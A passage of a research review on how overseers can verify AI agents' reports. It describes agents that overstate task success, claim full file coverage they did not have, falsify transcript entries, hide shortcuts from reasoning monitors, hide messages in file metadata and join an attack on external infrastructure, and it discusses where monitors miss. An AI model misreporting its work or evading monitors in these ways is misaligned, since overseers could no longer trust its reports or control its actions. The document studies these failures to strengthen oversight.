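To classify the errors, Yang and colleagues used a different set of reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had searched 20,574 sessions for problems that developers objected to. Yang and colleagues kept the cases of inaccurate self-reporting in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the error. They could classify 339 such claims.

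| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent raised a default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and promised the user all results, but the page still requested 100 |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one component for missing sound without ruling out the others |
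| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged before the fix existed |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to two categories. They are also not population rates. Users notice a still-broken feature more easily than a wrong explanation, which could inflate the share of overstated success.

Evidence that agents overstate their success also comes from sources other than users' complaints. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. It claimed full coverage in 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in another 27.5 per cent. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage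 missed 58 per cent of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. The researchers designed the five scenarios to require thorough reading, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary tasks.

If an agent read only some of the files, quotations from those cannot support a claim about every file. The citation would need to include a list of the files and evidence that the agent opened each one.

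### Three cases with real evidence

In one session Yang and colleagues examined, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting problems, and filtered the output to lines containing "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." Later validation found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print this summary alongside error messages. The line was evidence that the check had run, but not that it had found no problems.

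The researchers think showing this line next to the claim would have revealed the problem. That seems optimistic, because a reader who doesn't know Biome could easily take "No fixes applied" to mean that nothing needed fixing. A better citation would include the command, which shows that the agent had filtered the output. The checker has to determine whether the output gives the result of the whole check or only part of it.

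In another session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health result was real, but it listed an older commit (a saved version of the code). The old process was still running, and the new build had not started. The checker must therefore establish which version the evidence describes. A program could do this by comparing the commit in the health result with the commit that contains the fix, but if the citation omits the identifier and quotes only the word "healthy", neither a program nor a reader can see the mismatch. A similar comparison would have exposed a case in *AgentSWE* (2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run.

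Recording the source's version is not enough to solve this problem. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that ties each claim to an exact passage, a particular run and a version of the source. The program detected 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to substitute material from elsewhere. But the health result was an authentic record from the right system, so it could have had a valid receipt. The mistake was using it as evidence about newer code. Hu and colleagues deliberately check for tampering and support separately, and their simple word-overlap test for support accepted all 16 claims designed to mislead it.

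In the third case, an agent pushed its work to the wrong branch. It had been asked to update an existing pull request, which tracked a branch in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed to a new branch in the main repository and reported "Done." Citations for the tests and the push would both have been genuine. To find the error, a checker would have to compare the push with a separate record of the branch that the pull request tracked. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then pushed to the fork and confirmed that the pull request pointed to the new commit. That confirmation would have been the right evidence for "Done."

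### Tests under the wrong conditions

Evidence can be about the right object and version but come from different conditions than the claim describes. One agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the program that would normally load it. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start without hanging. It hung as soon as the user tried it in the real program. A citation that included the test's setup would have let a checker ask whether the test used the services the claim depended on.

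Sometimes even the full test output cannot show whether a claim is true. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Xueping Gao, 2026) describes a repair to the web framework Django. Programs often hold text in a buffer before displaying it, and a "flush" command should send it on at once, but in this case the command did nothing. The official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. One model's repair passed because it made every write trigger a flush, even though the flush command itself was still broken.

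Another model repaired the command properly and got the same test result, so quoting that result could not distinguish the two repairs. Gao told them apart by clearing the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit command. A checker would need a new experiment to find out whether the operation named in the claim had caused the result in the evidence.

### An automatic checker

Yang and colleagues used their four categories to build FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It receives a complete report and the transcript up to that point, but not the user's later objections. It picks out the checkable claims, compares them with the record and returns a verdict on each, with the evidence and its reasons. It uses the categories to check what the agent observed, what the evidence belongs to, how much of the task the agent completed and whether the agent established the causes it named.

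As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report. The comparison covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
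| Alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 2.24% | 4.17% |

These rates imply that FaithDetector caught 421 of 484 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms, while the baseline caught 289 and raised 78. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch, which the baseline missed.

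Both methods raised far fewer false alarms than the judges that Leung and colleagues tested, the best of which rejected 18 per cent of supported claims. Even the baseline did well, so a newer model and access to the whole transcript may explain much of the difference. In the earlier example of a report with 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported, FaithDetector's rates would give about 43 correct alarms and 21 false ones. An overseer could check all 64 by hand, but would still miss about seven unsupported claims.

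The true error rates may be higher, since the same team designed the detector and labelled the claims. The team acknowledges that the labels and the detector may share errors. The comparison also does not show that the four categories caused the improvement, because FaithDetector's instructions differed from the baseline's in other ways.

A simpler change to the instructions might achieve part of the gain. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested four model judges on 198 pairs of claims, each pair with one cited passage. One claim matched the passage and the other was slightly too strong, for example "will help" where the source had "may help". When asked only whether the passage supported each claim, the judges failed to score the justified wording higher in 47.2 per cent of comparisons. When asked whether the evidence justified the strength of the wording, they failed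 in 24.5 per cent. Adding a list of ways a claim can be too strong did not reduce failures further.

The tone of a report can also mislead a judge. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that on one benchmark, judges looking for false reports of success relied on confident closing language instead of verified changes. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65 on that benchmark, where 0.5 is chance.

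### How strict should the standard be?

A checker can also require more evidence than a claim needs. One agent reported that `npm install`, a command that installs JavaScript packages, had generated a file called `package-lock.json`. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file, and the transcript showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the installation succeeded. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not confirmed afterwards that the file existed. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports a similar disagreement on claims about Wikipedia articles, where a model judge required an explicit statement but human annotators had accepted an inference.

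But a checker that accepted every claim that normally follows from the evidence would be too lenient. A pushed fix normally reaches production, but in the "deployed and healthy" case it had not. Yang and colleagues suggest that the depth of checking should depend on the decision the report informs. By that rule, an overseer could accept the inference about the package file, since a mistake would usually be easy to correct, but should require direct evidence that a security fix is running.

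The standard used to check citations also affects how good a report appears. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five checkers on the same cited answers about scientific literature. The checkers judged between about 3 and 18 per cent of the citations unsupported. On human-labelled examples, the most lenient checker accepted 90 per cent of supported claims but caught only 54 per cent of unsupported ones. The strictest caught 97 per cent of unsupported claims but accepted only 25 per cent of supported ones. Much of the apparent increase in unsupported citations under stricter checking therefore came from rejecting citations that did support their claims.

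Goo and colleagues recommend using human-labelled examples to set a threshold that catches a chosen share of unsupported claims. This worked when new claims resembled the examples. But a threshold that caught 90 per cent of easy cases, where the cited passage was the wrong one, caught only 37 per cent of harder cases, where the passage was on topic but did not support the specific claim. The health check and the push to the wrong branch resemble the harder cases, so an overseer should include examples like them when setting a threshold.

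The writer can often avoid the dilemma by stating the inference openly, as in "The installation succeeded, which normally creates `package-lock.json`, but the agent did not check for the file." This would satisfy a strict checker without withholding useful information.

### Reports that carry their evidence

Yang and colleagues propose that when an agent reports that work is complete, it should name the version the claim concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and anything that remains unverified. For the plugin, they suggest reporting that it started with a mock client in 19 milliseconds and that startup in the real program "remains to be checked".

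Nobody appears to have tested whether such reports from coding agents improve readers' decisions. The closest experiment, *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), examined what agents write. It gave six models 100 invented tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example because a test program had crashed. Under ordinary instructions, 22.8 per cent of responses falsely claimed success. An instruction to avoid unsupported claims and disclose limitations reduced this to 9.3 per cent. Requiring separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action reduced it to 0.8 per cent, and the share of useful responses rose from 74.9 to 98.8 per cent.

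These tasks were much simpler than the cases from SWE-chat. The failures were obvious, whereas the agent that reported "Done" had passing tests and a successful push. Because every task involved a failure, the experiment cannot show whether the required fields would make agents withhold justified claims of success. The wording of the instructions changed along with the fields, so it is unclear which change helped.

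A model that is given the evidence can still claim more than the evidence supports. In another experiment, Gao gave two small, older models records of software checks, some of them incomplete. The models delivered 122 of the 128 expected outputs, all with correct verdicts. However, 16 of these outputs misreported facts and another 11 claimed more than the records allowed, which left 95 with the verdict, facts and scope all right.

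Software can also help the reader find the relevant evidence. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that links an agent's claims to the actions, files and checks behind them. In one demonstration, the agent's final status mentioned one passing test run, while the tool showed which behaviour each of the agent's checks had covered. A language model creates these links and can get them wrong. The paper gives two demonstrations but does not test whether reviewers find more errors with the tool.

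Yang and colleagues outline an evaluation that compares an overstated report, a faithful one and one that hedges too much, all describing the same work by an agent. Researchers could adapt it to test readers by giving each reviewer one of the three reports and asking them to decide whether to accept the work. This would show whether the faithful report prevents bad approvals without causing reviewers to reject good work.

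## What can quotations not establish?

A quotation shows what one part of the record contains. That is enough to support a claim such as "The agent asked for help". But oversight reports also state how many agents did something, that no agent did it, why it happened and what an agent meant by it, and those claims need other kinds of evidence.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would establish it |
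|---|---|---|
| An event | "The agent opened a pull request" | The line that records it |
| A total | "A fifth of the agents wanted to tamper with their transcripts" | The dataset, the search and its definitions, and the search's error rates |
| An absence | "No agent committed sabotage" | Proof of what the search covered, and of how many real cases it would have caught |
| A cause | "The experiment crashed the agents" | A comparison with what happened without the experiment |
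| An intention | "The agent meant to deceive the reviewers" | Sometimes nothing in the record |

Totals depend heavily on definitions. In its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, METR reported that at least 20 per cent of the agents in its data expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other forms of tampering with the scorer, were around 50 per cent. An analysis agent could support either figure with a genuine quotation from every agent it counted. Totals also depend on error rates. If a scanner flags 90 transcripts, 60 of them correctly, and catches 60 per cent of the real cases, the true total is about 100, but someone who checked all 90 citations would count only 60.

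In the same investigation, one agent warned others to stop an experiment because all the volunteers had gone quiet. The volunteers had been feeding oversized output into the responses to their own commands. Quoting the warning shows only that the agent blamed the experiment, not that the experiment was the cause. The investigators therefore checked when agents had stopped running. Seven had stopped in the five minutes before the warning, and no other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. This makes the agent's explanation more likely, though the team had no chance to confirm it. The team also could not run comparisons on the internal model behind most of the activity to learn why the agents behaved as they did, because OpenAI had deactivated the model.

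Intentions are harder still to establish, even when an agent's written reasoning is available. One agent reasoned that a different way of loading code would look less suspicious. METR lists this among its strongest examples of agents trying to avoid detection by people, but an analysis agent argued that the remark was about software that rejected malicious-looking web addresses. The words fit both readings, so a careful report would quote them and leave the question open.

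### Does a person approve every external email?

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes deciding what evidence a claim needs before examining any. To be auditable, a claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

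The paper works through an invented case in which a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao narrows this to the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a particular policy. That policy requires a grant for each such email, which is a permission issued by a separate authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the exact attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email.

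Three records are relevant to the claim: the agent's log, the server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that every external email must pass through. There are three possible verdicts.

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one email covered by the claim broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the records demonstrably include every email covered by the claim, and each one complied.
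- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names what is missing.

The case then goes through five states of the evidence.

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration does not record any emails |
| All three logs agree on one email, and the server recorded a person's approval | This email complied |
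| The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation and the gateway logged the delivery, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| The agent's log names no grant for an email, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| The gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, and the agent's log shows three | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account |

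In the third state, an analysis agent could quote the confirmation word for word as evidence that a person had approved the email. The quotation would be genuine, but it would show only that the interface had logged a confirmation under someone's account. The policy requires a grant, and the missing grant counts as a violation because the server's log is complete. In the fourth state, the log is lost, so the grant may have existed and reporting a violation would be a mistake.

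One violation contradicts the claim, but quoted approvals can't support it, however many there are, because the agent may have sent another email that nobody quoted. Zhao proves more generally that if a claim is true in one possible history and false in another, and both would leave identical records, then any rule that returns "supported" or "contradicted" from those records would be wrong in one of the histories. An agent that leaves an email out of its own log creates this situation. To support the claim, the auditor needs a trustworthy record that the agent does not write, such as the gateway's.

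Even with all the records, the auditor could not tell what the person who approved an email had understood or intended. The method also suits some policies better than others, because logged fields can show who received an email but not whether the text disclosed a client's identity. Zhao acknowledges that the method is untested and suggests testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

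### How much does a clean search show?

"No sabotage was found" may be true because there was none or because nobody looked hard. If somebody checked a random sample, readers can use simple arithmetic to work out how much misconduct could remain.

Let *p* be the share of transcripts that contain sabotage. A randomly chosen transcript is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* random transcripts are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this probability to 5 per cent:

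1. (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
2. *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true share were higher than 3/*n*, a sample of *n* would be clean less than 5 per cent of the time, so 3/*n* is the 95 per cent upper bound on that share.

The calculation assumes that a check never misses sabotage. If the scanner catches a fraction *r* of real cases (its recall), each check finds sabotage with probability *rp* instead of *p*, and the bound becomes 3/(*rn*). Disease surveys use the same correction. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* multiplies an infection's prevalence by the test's sensitivity, which is another name for recall.

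For 300 clean transcripts, the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent, with perfect recall, and 3/180, or about 1.7 per cent, with a recall of 0.6. A collection of 100,000 transcripts could therefore contain up to about 1,000 cases of sabotage at the first bound and 1,700 at the second. Both figures are too high for an overseer who worries about a single serious case. Lowering the bound to one transcript in 10,000 would require checking 30,000 transcripts with a perfect scanner, or 50,000 with the weaker one.

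Scanning the whole collection helps, but it does not prove that something is absent unless the scanner is perfect. If three transcripts contain sabotage and the scanner independently has a 0.4 probability of missing each one, it will miss all three about 6 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

That multiplication also assumes that the misses are independent. If all three agents used the same trick, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the scanner cannot recognise it, there is a 40 per cent chance that the scanner will miss all three. Correlated misses undermine the bound for samples in the same way. Suppose a scanner catches every crude case and no subtle ones, so its recall is 0.6 on a test set in which six in ten cases are crude. A clean result on 300 transcripts would put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the rate of crude sabotage, but no bound on the rate of subtle sabotage.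 Scanning more transcripts or rerunning the same scanner would not reveal the subtle cases.

METR's sweep for falsified commands found them in 96 transcripts but missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. The investigators think it missed them mainly because the falsification was often complex and happened in background processes, which the model had trouble following. Other cases like these would be hard to find for the same reason. The team's searches for agents deceiving people found only weak examples, but the team rightly warned that it could have missed clearer ones, especially if there were only a few.

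An analysis agent's recall depends on both how much it reads and what it recognises. In the file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues, agents reported a planted defect 83.2 per cent of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8 per cent when they had not. An agent that recognised 83 per cent of what it read, but read only half of each transcript, would have a recall of about 0.42 if the evidence were equally likely to be anywhere in the transcript. The bound for 300 transcripts would then be about 2.4 per cent.

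A list of opened files is weak evidence that an agent read them. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. In 17.8 per cent of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. A program should therefore record which lines entered the model's context, including those that sub-agents read. When the researchers required agents to delegate part of the work, the agents covered more files. But depending on the model, 83 to 100 per cent of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the gap.

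### Did the investigators have the right transcripts?

The sampling bound applies only to the collection the sample came from. METR's investigators had a good way to test whether their collection was complete. They had the messages on the board and, separately, the transcripts of the agents that might have written them, so they could pick a random message and look for its author's transcript.

The team first tried to trace 100 messages to their writers using the roughly 285 transcripts it had on its second visit. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could identify who wrote only three of them. OpenAI searched more closely and identified the writers of six. It then ran a larger test and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. Every quotation in the team's draft could have been accurate even though most of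 the attack was missing from its data. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set of transcripts.

On the third visit, the investigators drew another 100 random messages from the week of the incident, excluding file fragments. An analysis agent exhaustively searched the roughly 1,300 transcripts for the action that had written each message. It found the exact tool call for 93. For six more, it found only the agent that had probably written the message or the script behind it. It could not trace the last one.

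METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. One failure in a sample of 100 gives an upper bound of about 4.7 per cent on the failure rate, so the sample alone supports "at least 95 per cent" better than "well over". The transcripts contain only a bit over 90 per cent of the activity, because some end early and others lost material when the agents' containers reset.

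The test could not detect agents that read the board without posting or that communicated only through other channels, although the team's other searches suggest that those channels carried a small minority of the communication. It also measured whether the investigators had the transcripts, not whether the analysis agents had read them well.

### Misleading reports made of true lines

A report can mislead its reader even if every quotation in it is genuine and supports the claim beside it. During the attack, one agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope." Quoted alone, this could support the claim that the agent recognised the limits of its task. But in the next two sentences, the agent reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were exploiting external infrastructure too, and decided to continue. Many agents noticed that the attack was wrong,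 so an analysis agent could fill a page with such quotations. The overseer could not learn from them that, as METR found, these concerns rarely limited what the agents did.

Reports have to omit some actions, because a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the session log. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared the reports in coding agents' final messages with logs of the agents' actions, using the same collection of real sessions as Yang and colleagues. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers used a language model to match many of the claims to actions and found, when they checked its work by hand, that it was too lenient.

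The omissions in the reports were systematic. When an agent followed its plan, its report tended to match what it had done. The further it departed from the plan, the more the order of steps in its report resembled the plan instead of the log, with a correlation of 0.55. The measure is coarse, because it sorts actions into only six types and most reports contain few claims, and it does not measure intent. But overseers particularly need to know about departures from the plan, and the reports tended to obscure them.

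True statements can mislead when they are deliberately selected. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave language models true posts chosen to suggest rumours that no single post established. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumours more than 65 per cent of the time, and acceptance stayed above 50 per cent after a majority vote or a review by another model. In one case, the posts reported that a police officer was present at the start of an attack and later that he had died, and a model wrongly concluded that he had been the first victim. Checking each post would not have exposed the mistake, because the posts were true and the model had inferred a false connection between them.

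An overseer usually can't tell from the report whether an omission was deliberate. An analysis agent could write the same text whether it ran out of time, sided with the agent it was reading about, or was hiding something. The remedies therefore have to work whatever the reason for the omission.

### What could reveal an omission?

The simplest remedy is for ordinary software to draw a random sample of the record and show it to the overseer alongside the report, so that the analysis agent has no influence over which entries are sampled. The software should record how it drew the sample so that someone else can repeat the draw. If a language model picks the sample, it may choose entries that seem typical or interesting. METR based one estimate, that over 90 per cent of the entries outside the message board related to cheating, on a "random sample selected by GPT-5.6 Sol". The sampling arithmetic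 applies if the model used a random-number generator, but not if it picked the entries itself. Even a properly random sample is poor at finding rare events, as the 3/*n* bound shows.

Planted test cases measure recall directly. The overseer adds transcripts with known misconduct to the collection and counts how many the analysis agent reports. If the agent reports 30 of 50, the estimated recall is 0.6, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.46 to 0.74. If the agent then reports no misconduct in 300 other transcripts, the upper bound on the misconduct rate is about 1.7 per cent at a recall of 0.6 and about 2.2 per cent at the low end of the interval.

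The planted cases have to be realistic and possible to find. Smyth and colleagues checked that a model reported each planted defect when given only the relevant files, and stopped reporting it once they had removed the defect. The overseer should also estimate recall separately for each kind of misconduct, since an average can hide one that the agent always misses. The overseer cannot plant kinds of misconduct that nobody has thought of. A dishonest analysis agent that recognised the planted cases could also report them and conceal the real ones.

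An overseer can also require the report to give the best evidence against each of its conclusions. This is especially valuable for a claim about every email or every agent, because under Zhao's rules one confirmed exception disproves it. If the agent reports "no contrary evidence", it should list what it looked for and where. The requirement would probably help most with reports that are one-sided through carelessness. But an agent cannot report evidence that it overlooked, and a dishonest one could offer a weak objection and leave out the serious one. A more demanding version has a second AI system argue against the report, as debate experiments do.

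A second analyst from another developer is less likely to share the first's reasons for concealing something, but may make the same honest mistakes. If two analysts each miss 40 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both will miss only 16 per cent. But *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that when errors are correlated, the joint miss rate approaches that of a single reviewer, which in this example is 40 per cent.

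There is good evidence that models' errors are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, which favours choosing models from different developers. However, it also found higher correlation between more accurate models. Switching to another kind of model may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specially for rubric judgements.

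None of these papers measured what models leave out when they read transcripts, so overseers would have to test their own pair of analysts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes such a test for software, using a set of known flaws and some flawless examples. The overseer measures how often both systems miss the same flaw, separately for each type of flaw, and repeats the test whenever either model changes. The same transcripts with planted problems could measure both one analyst's recall and how often two analysts miss the same problem.

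Most of these remedies look for misconduct that someone has already described, so Sloan's point that reading for oneself raises new questions still applies. A METR search for unsanctioned communication missed a channel in which agents hid messages in the properties of stored files. The team found it through a different search, for agents deleting messages. Reading 30 random excerpts reveals little about how common misconduct is, since even if none contains any, the rate could plausibly be as high as 10 per cent (3/30, by the rule of three). But the reader may notice something that nobody had thought to ask a scanner to find.

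## Can the underlying record be trusted?

Random samples and planted test cases can show how well an analysis agent reads a record, but neither tests whether the record is accurate. As Zhao points out, trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it.

### Who wrote the evidence?

The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence about an agent's actions, starting with the kind that the agent controls least.

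| Evidence | Who writes it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| System logs that the agent cannot alter | A separate server or gateway | They may miss actions that took another route |
| Tool outputs | The program that the agent ran | The agent chose the command and may have influenced the result |
| The agent's messages | The agent | They may be mistaken or written to persuade |
| The agent's written reasoning | The agent | It may leave out what actually led to the action |
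| The agent's own summary | The agent, after the event | It adds new errors and omissions to those above |

Which part of the record is the best evidence depends on the claim. For the claim "The agent told the user that all tests had passed", the agent's message is the best possible evidence, whether or not any tests passed. The agent's written reasoning may be better evidence of its intentions than its messages, because it writes the messages for an audience.

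*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on recording what agents do, sorts the links in a record by origin. The software that runs the agent can log a link directly, such as which command produced an output. A person or model can infer a link afterwards, such as which step caused a failure. The agent can also declare a link itself, by citing a source or explaining its decision, and the survey treats this as the weakest origin.

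A single sentence in an oversight report can mix these origins. In "The agent reran the tests because it doubted its fix", the log shows the rerun, but the reason may come only from the agent's own account. Wang and colleagues would have the report label the reason as declared and have someone test it, for example by replaying the run.

### Falsified and missing entries

In its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, METR found falsified entries, all small in scale, in over 7 per cent of the transcripts it reviewed. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. A citation requirement could create the same motive, because an agent that expects an overseer to check its transcript has a reason to alter it.

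METR also looked for subtler falsification and for transcripts falsified extensively to serve a larger goal, and found neither. It acknowledges that a sufficiently successful attempt might leave no trace in the transcript, but argues that there would then probably be some attempts of intermediate severity too. This argument is reasonable for an incident in which over a thousand agents shared their experiments, but it would be much weaker for a single agent working alone.

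Container resets also left small gaps in the transcripts. If a system outside the container numbered the entries, a missing number would at least show that an entry was lost.

The timing of a copy matters too. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation ended. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the cluster that hosted the board, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they materially altered the board, because the attempts it saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try. But it can't rule this out, and a copy from 13 July would have left much less room for doubt.

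### Does written reasoning show what a model did?

A model's written reasoning can reveal misconduct that is hard to recognise from its actions alone. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* showed this with o3-mini, an earlier reasoning model, on coding tasks where it could cheat. A monitor that read the model's reasoning could be far more effective than one that saw only its actions and outputs, even when the monitor was a weaker model. But the reasoning is still text that the model produced, and as Wang and colleagues put it, a reasoning trace is not an observation of the computation behind the output.

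Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives further measurements. Terms related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common. An overseer who searched the reasoning for such terms would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed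 roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so these rates may not apply to Google's released models.

Some arithmetic shows how much these rates matter. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs contain a shortcut, and that the reasoning in the other 900 never mentions one. An overseer picks a run whose reasoning mentions no shortcut:

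- If the model hides 11.2 per cent of its shortcuts, about 11 of the 911 runs with clean reasoning contain one, or 1.2 per cent.
- If it hides 36.4 per cent, about 36 of 936 do, or 3.9 per cent.
- If it hides 80 per cent, 80 of 980 do, or 8.2 per cent.

In the last case, clean reasoning provides almost no reassurance, since 10 per cent of all runs contain a shortcut anyway. Experiments without any penalty on reasoning have found hiding rates that high. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises a study by Chen and colleagues, who gave models questions with hints. The models disclosed using the hints in well under 20 per cent of cases. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can flag bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

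But using a hint takes little thought, and a model's reasoning may reveal more when the model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that support this. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests how task difficulty affects the role of reasoning by inserting errors into the reasoning and measuring whether the model's continuation follows them. If complicated misconduct requires written planning, overseers are more likely to spot it in the reasoning than they are to spot a small shortcut.

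Even genuine reasoning can give a false impression of how an agent made a decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes evidence that models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so a passage that weighs two options may not record a real choice between them. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carried out the decisions they stated but failed to draw correct conclusions from their own reasoning. This suggests that a statement like "I will deploy now" is better evidence of what an agent did next than the reasoning before it is of why the agent did it.

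Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, but nobody knew this when the model was released because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist. An overseer may therefore have to reassess old evidence when researchers learn more about the model that wrote it.

### How to protect a record

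An operator can make later changes to a record much harder to hide. A full set of protections has five steps:

1. **Log outside the agent's reach.** The software that runs the agent's tools sends each entry to a separate server, and the agent has no credentials for that server.
2. **Make the storage append-only.** The server accepts new entries but refuses to change or delete old ones.
3. **Link the entries in a hash chain.** A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and any change to the text almost certainly changes the code. The program calculates each entry's hash from its content together with the previous hash.
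4. **Give a checkpoint to someone else.** The server regularly sends its latest hash to another party, such as an auditor.
5. **Compare the log with an independent record.** Every action in one should appear in the other.

The first two steps prevent tampering as long as nobody gains control of the server. If somebody does, the hash chain and the checkpoint can reveal tampering, which makes the log tamper-evident. Zhao cautions that no check can show that a log is tamper-proof.

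The constructed log from earlier can illustrate the chain. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | The program calculates the hash from | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction: run the full test suite, then deploy | Entry 1 | 6d1a |
| 2 | Command: run the tests of one module | 6d1a and entry 2 | c804 |
| 3 | Output: "38 passed, 2 skipped" | c804 and entry 3 | 27fe |

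Suppose an intruder changes entry 2 to "run the full test suite". The new text gives a different hash, say 91b3, which doesn't match the stored c804. If the intruder replaces c804 as well, entry 3 fails the check, because the program calculated its hash, 27fe, from c804. The intruder then has to recalculate entry 3's hash too, which gives, say, 5a60.

The altered chain is consistent, so nobody could detect the change from the log alone. But an auditor who received 27fe as a checkpoint would see that the chain now ends in 5a60. The checkpoint would also reveal the deletion of entry 3, which would otherwise leave a valid chain of two entries. It can't protect entries written after it, so with hourly checkpoints an intruder could rewrite up to an hour of the log unnoticed.

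A hash chain can show that nobody changed an entry such as "38 passed" after the server received it, but not that the entry was true. It also can't reveal an event that nobody logged, which is why Zhao separates integrity from completeness and why the comparison with an independent record is necessary.

In Zhao's invented case, all three logs had the same recipient and attachment hash for the compliant email, with times no more than four seconds apart. Zhao recommends logging a shared identifier with every email to make such comparisons reliable.

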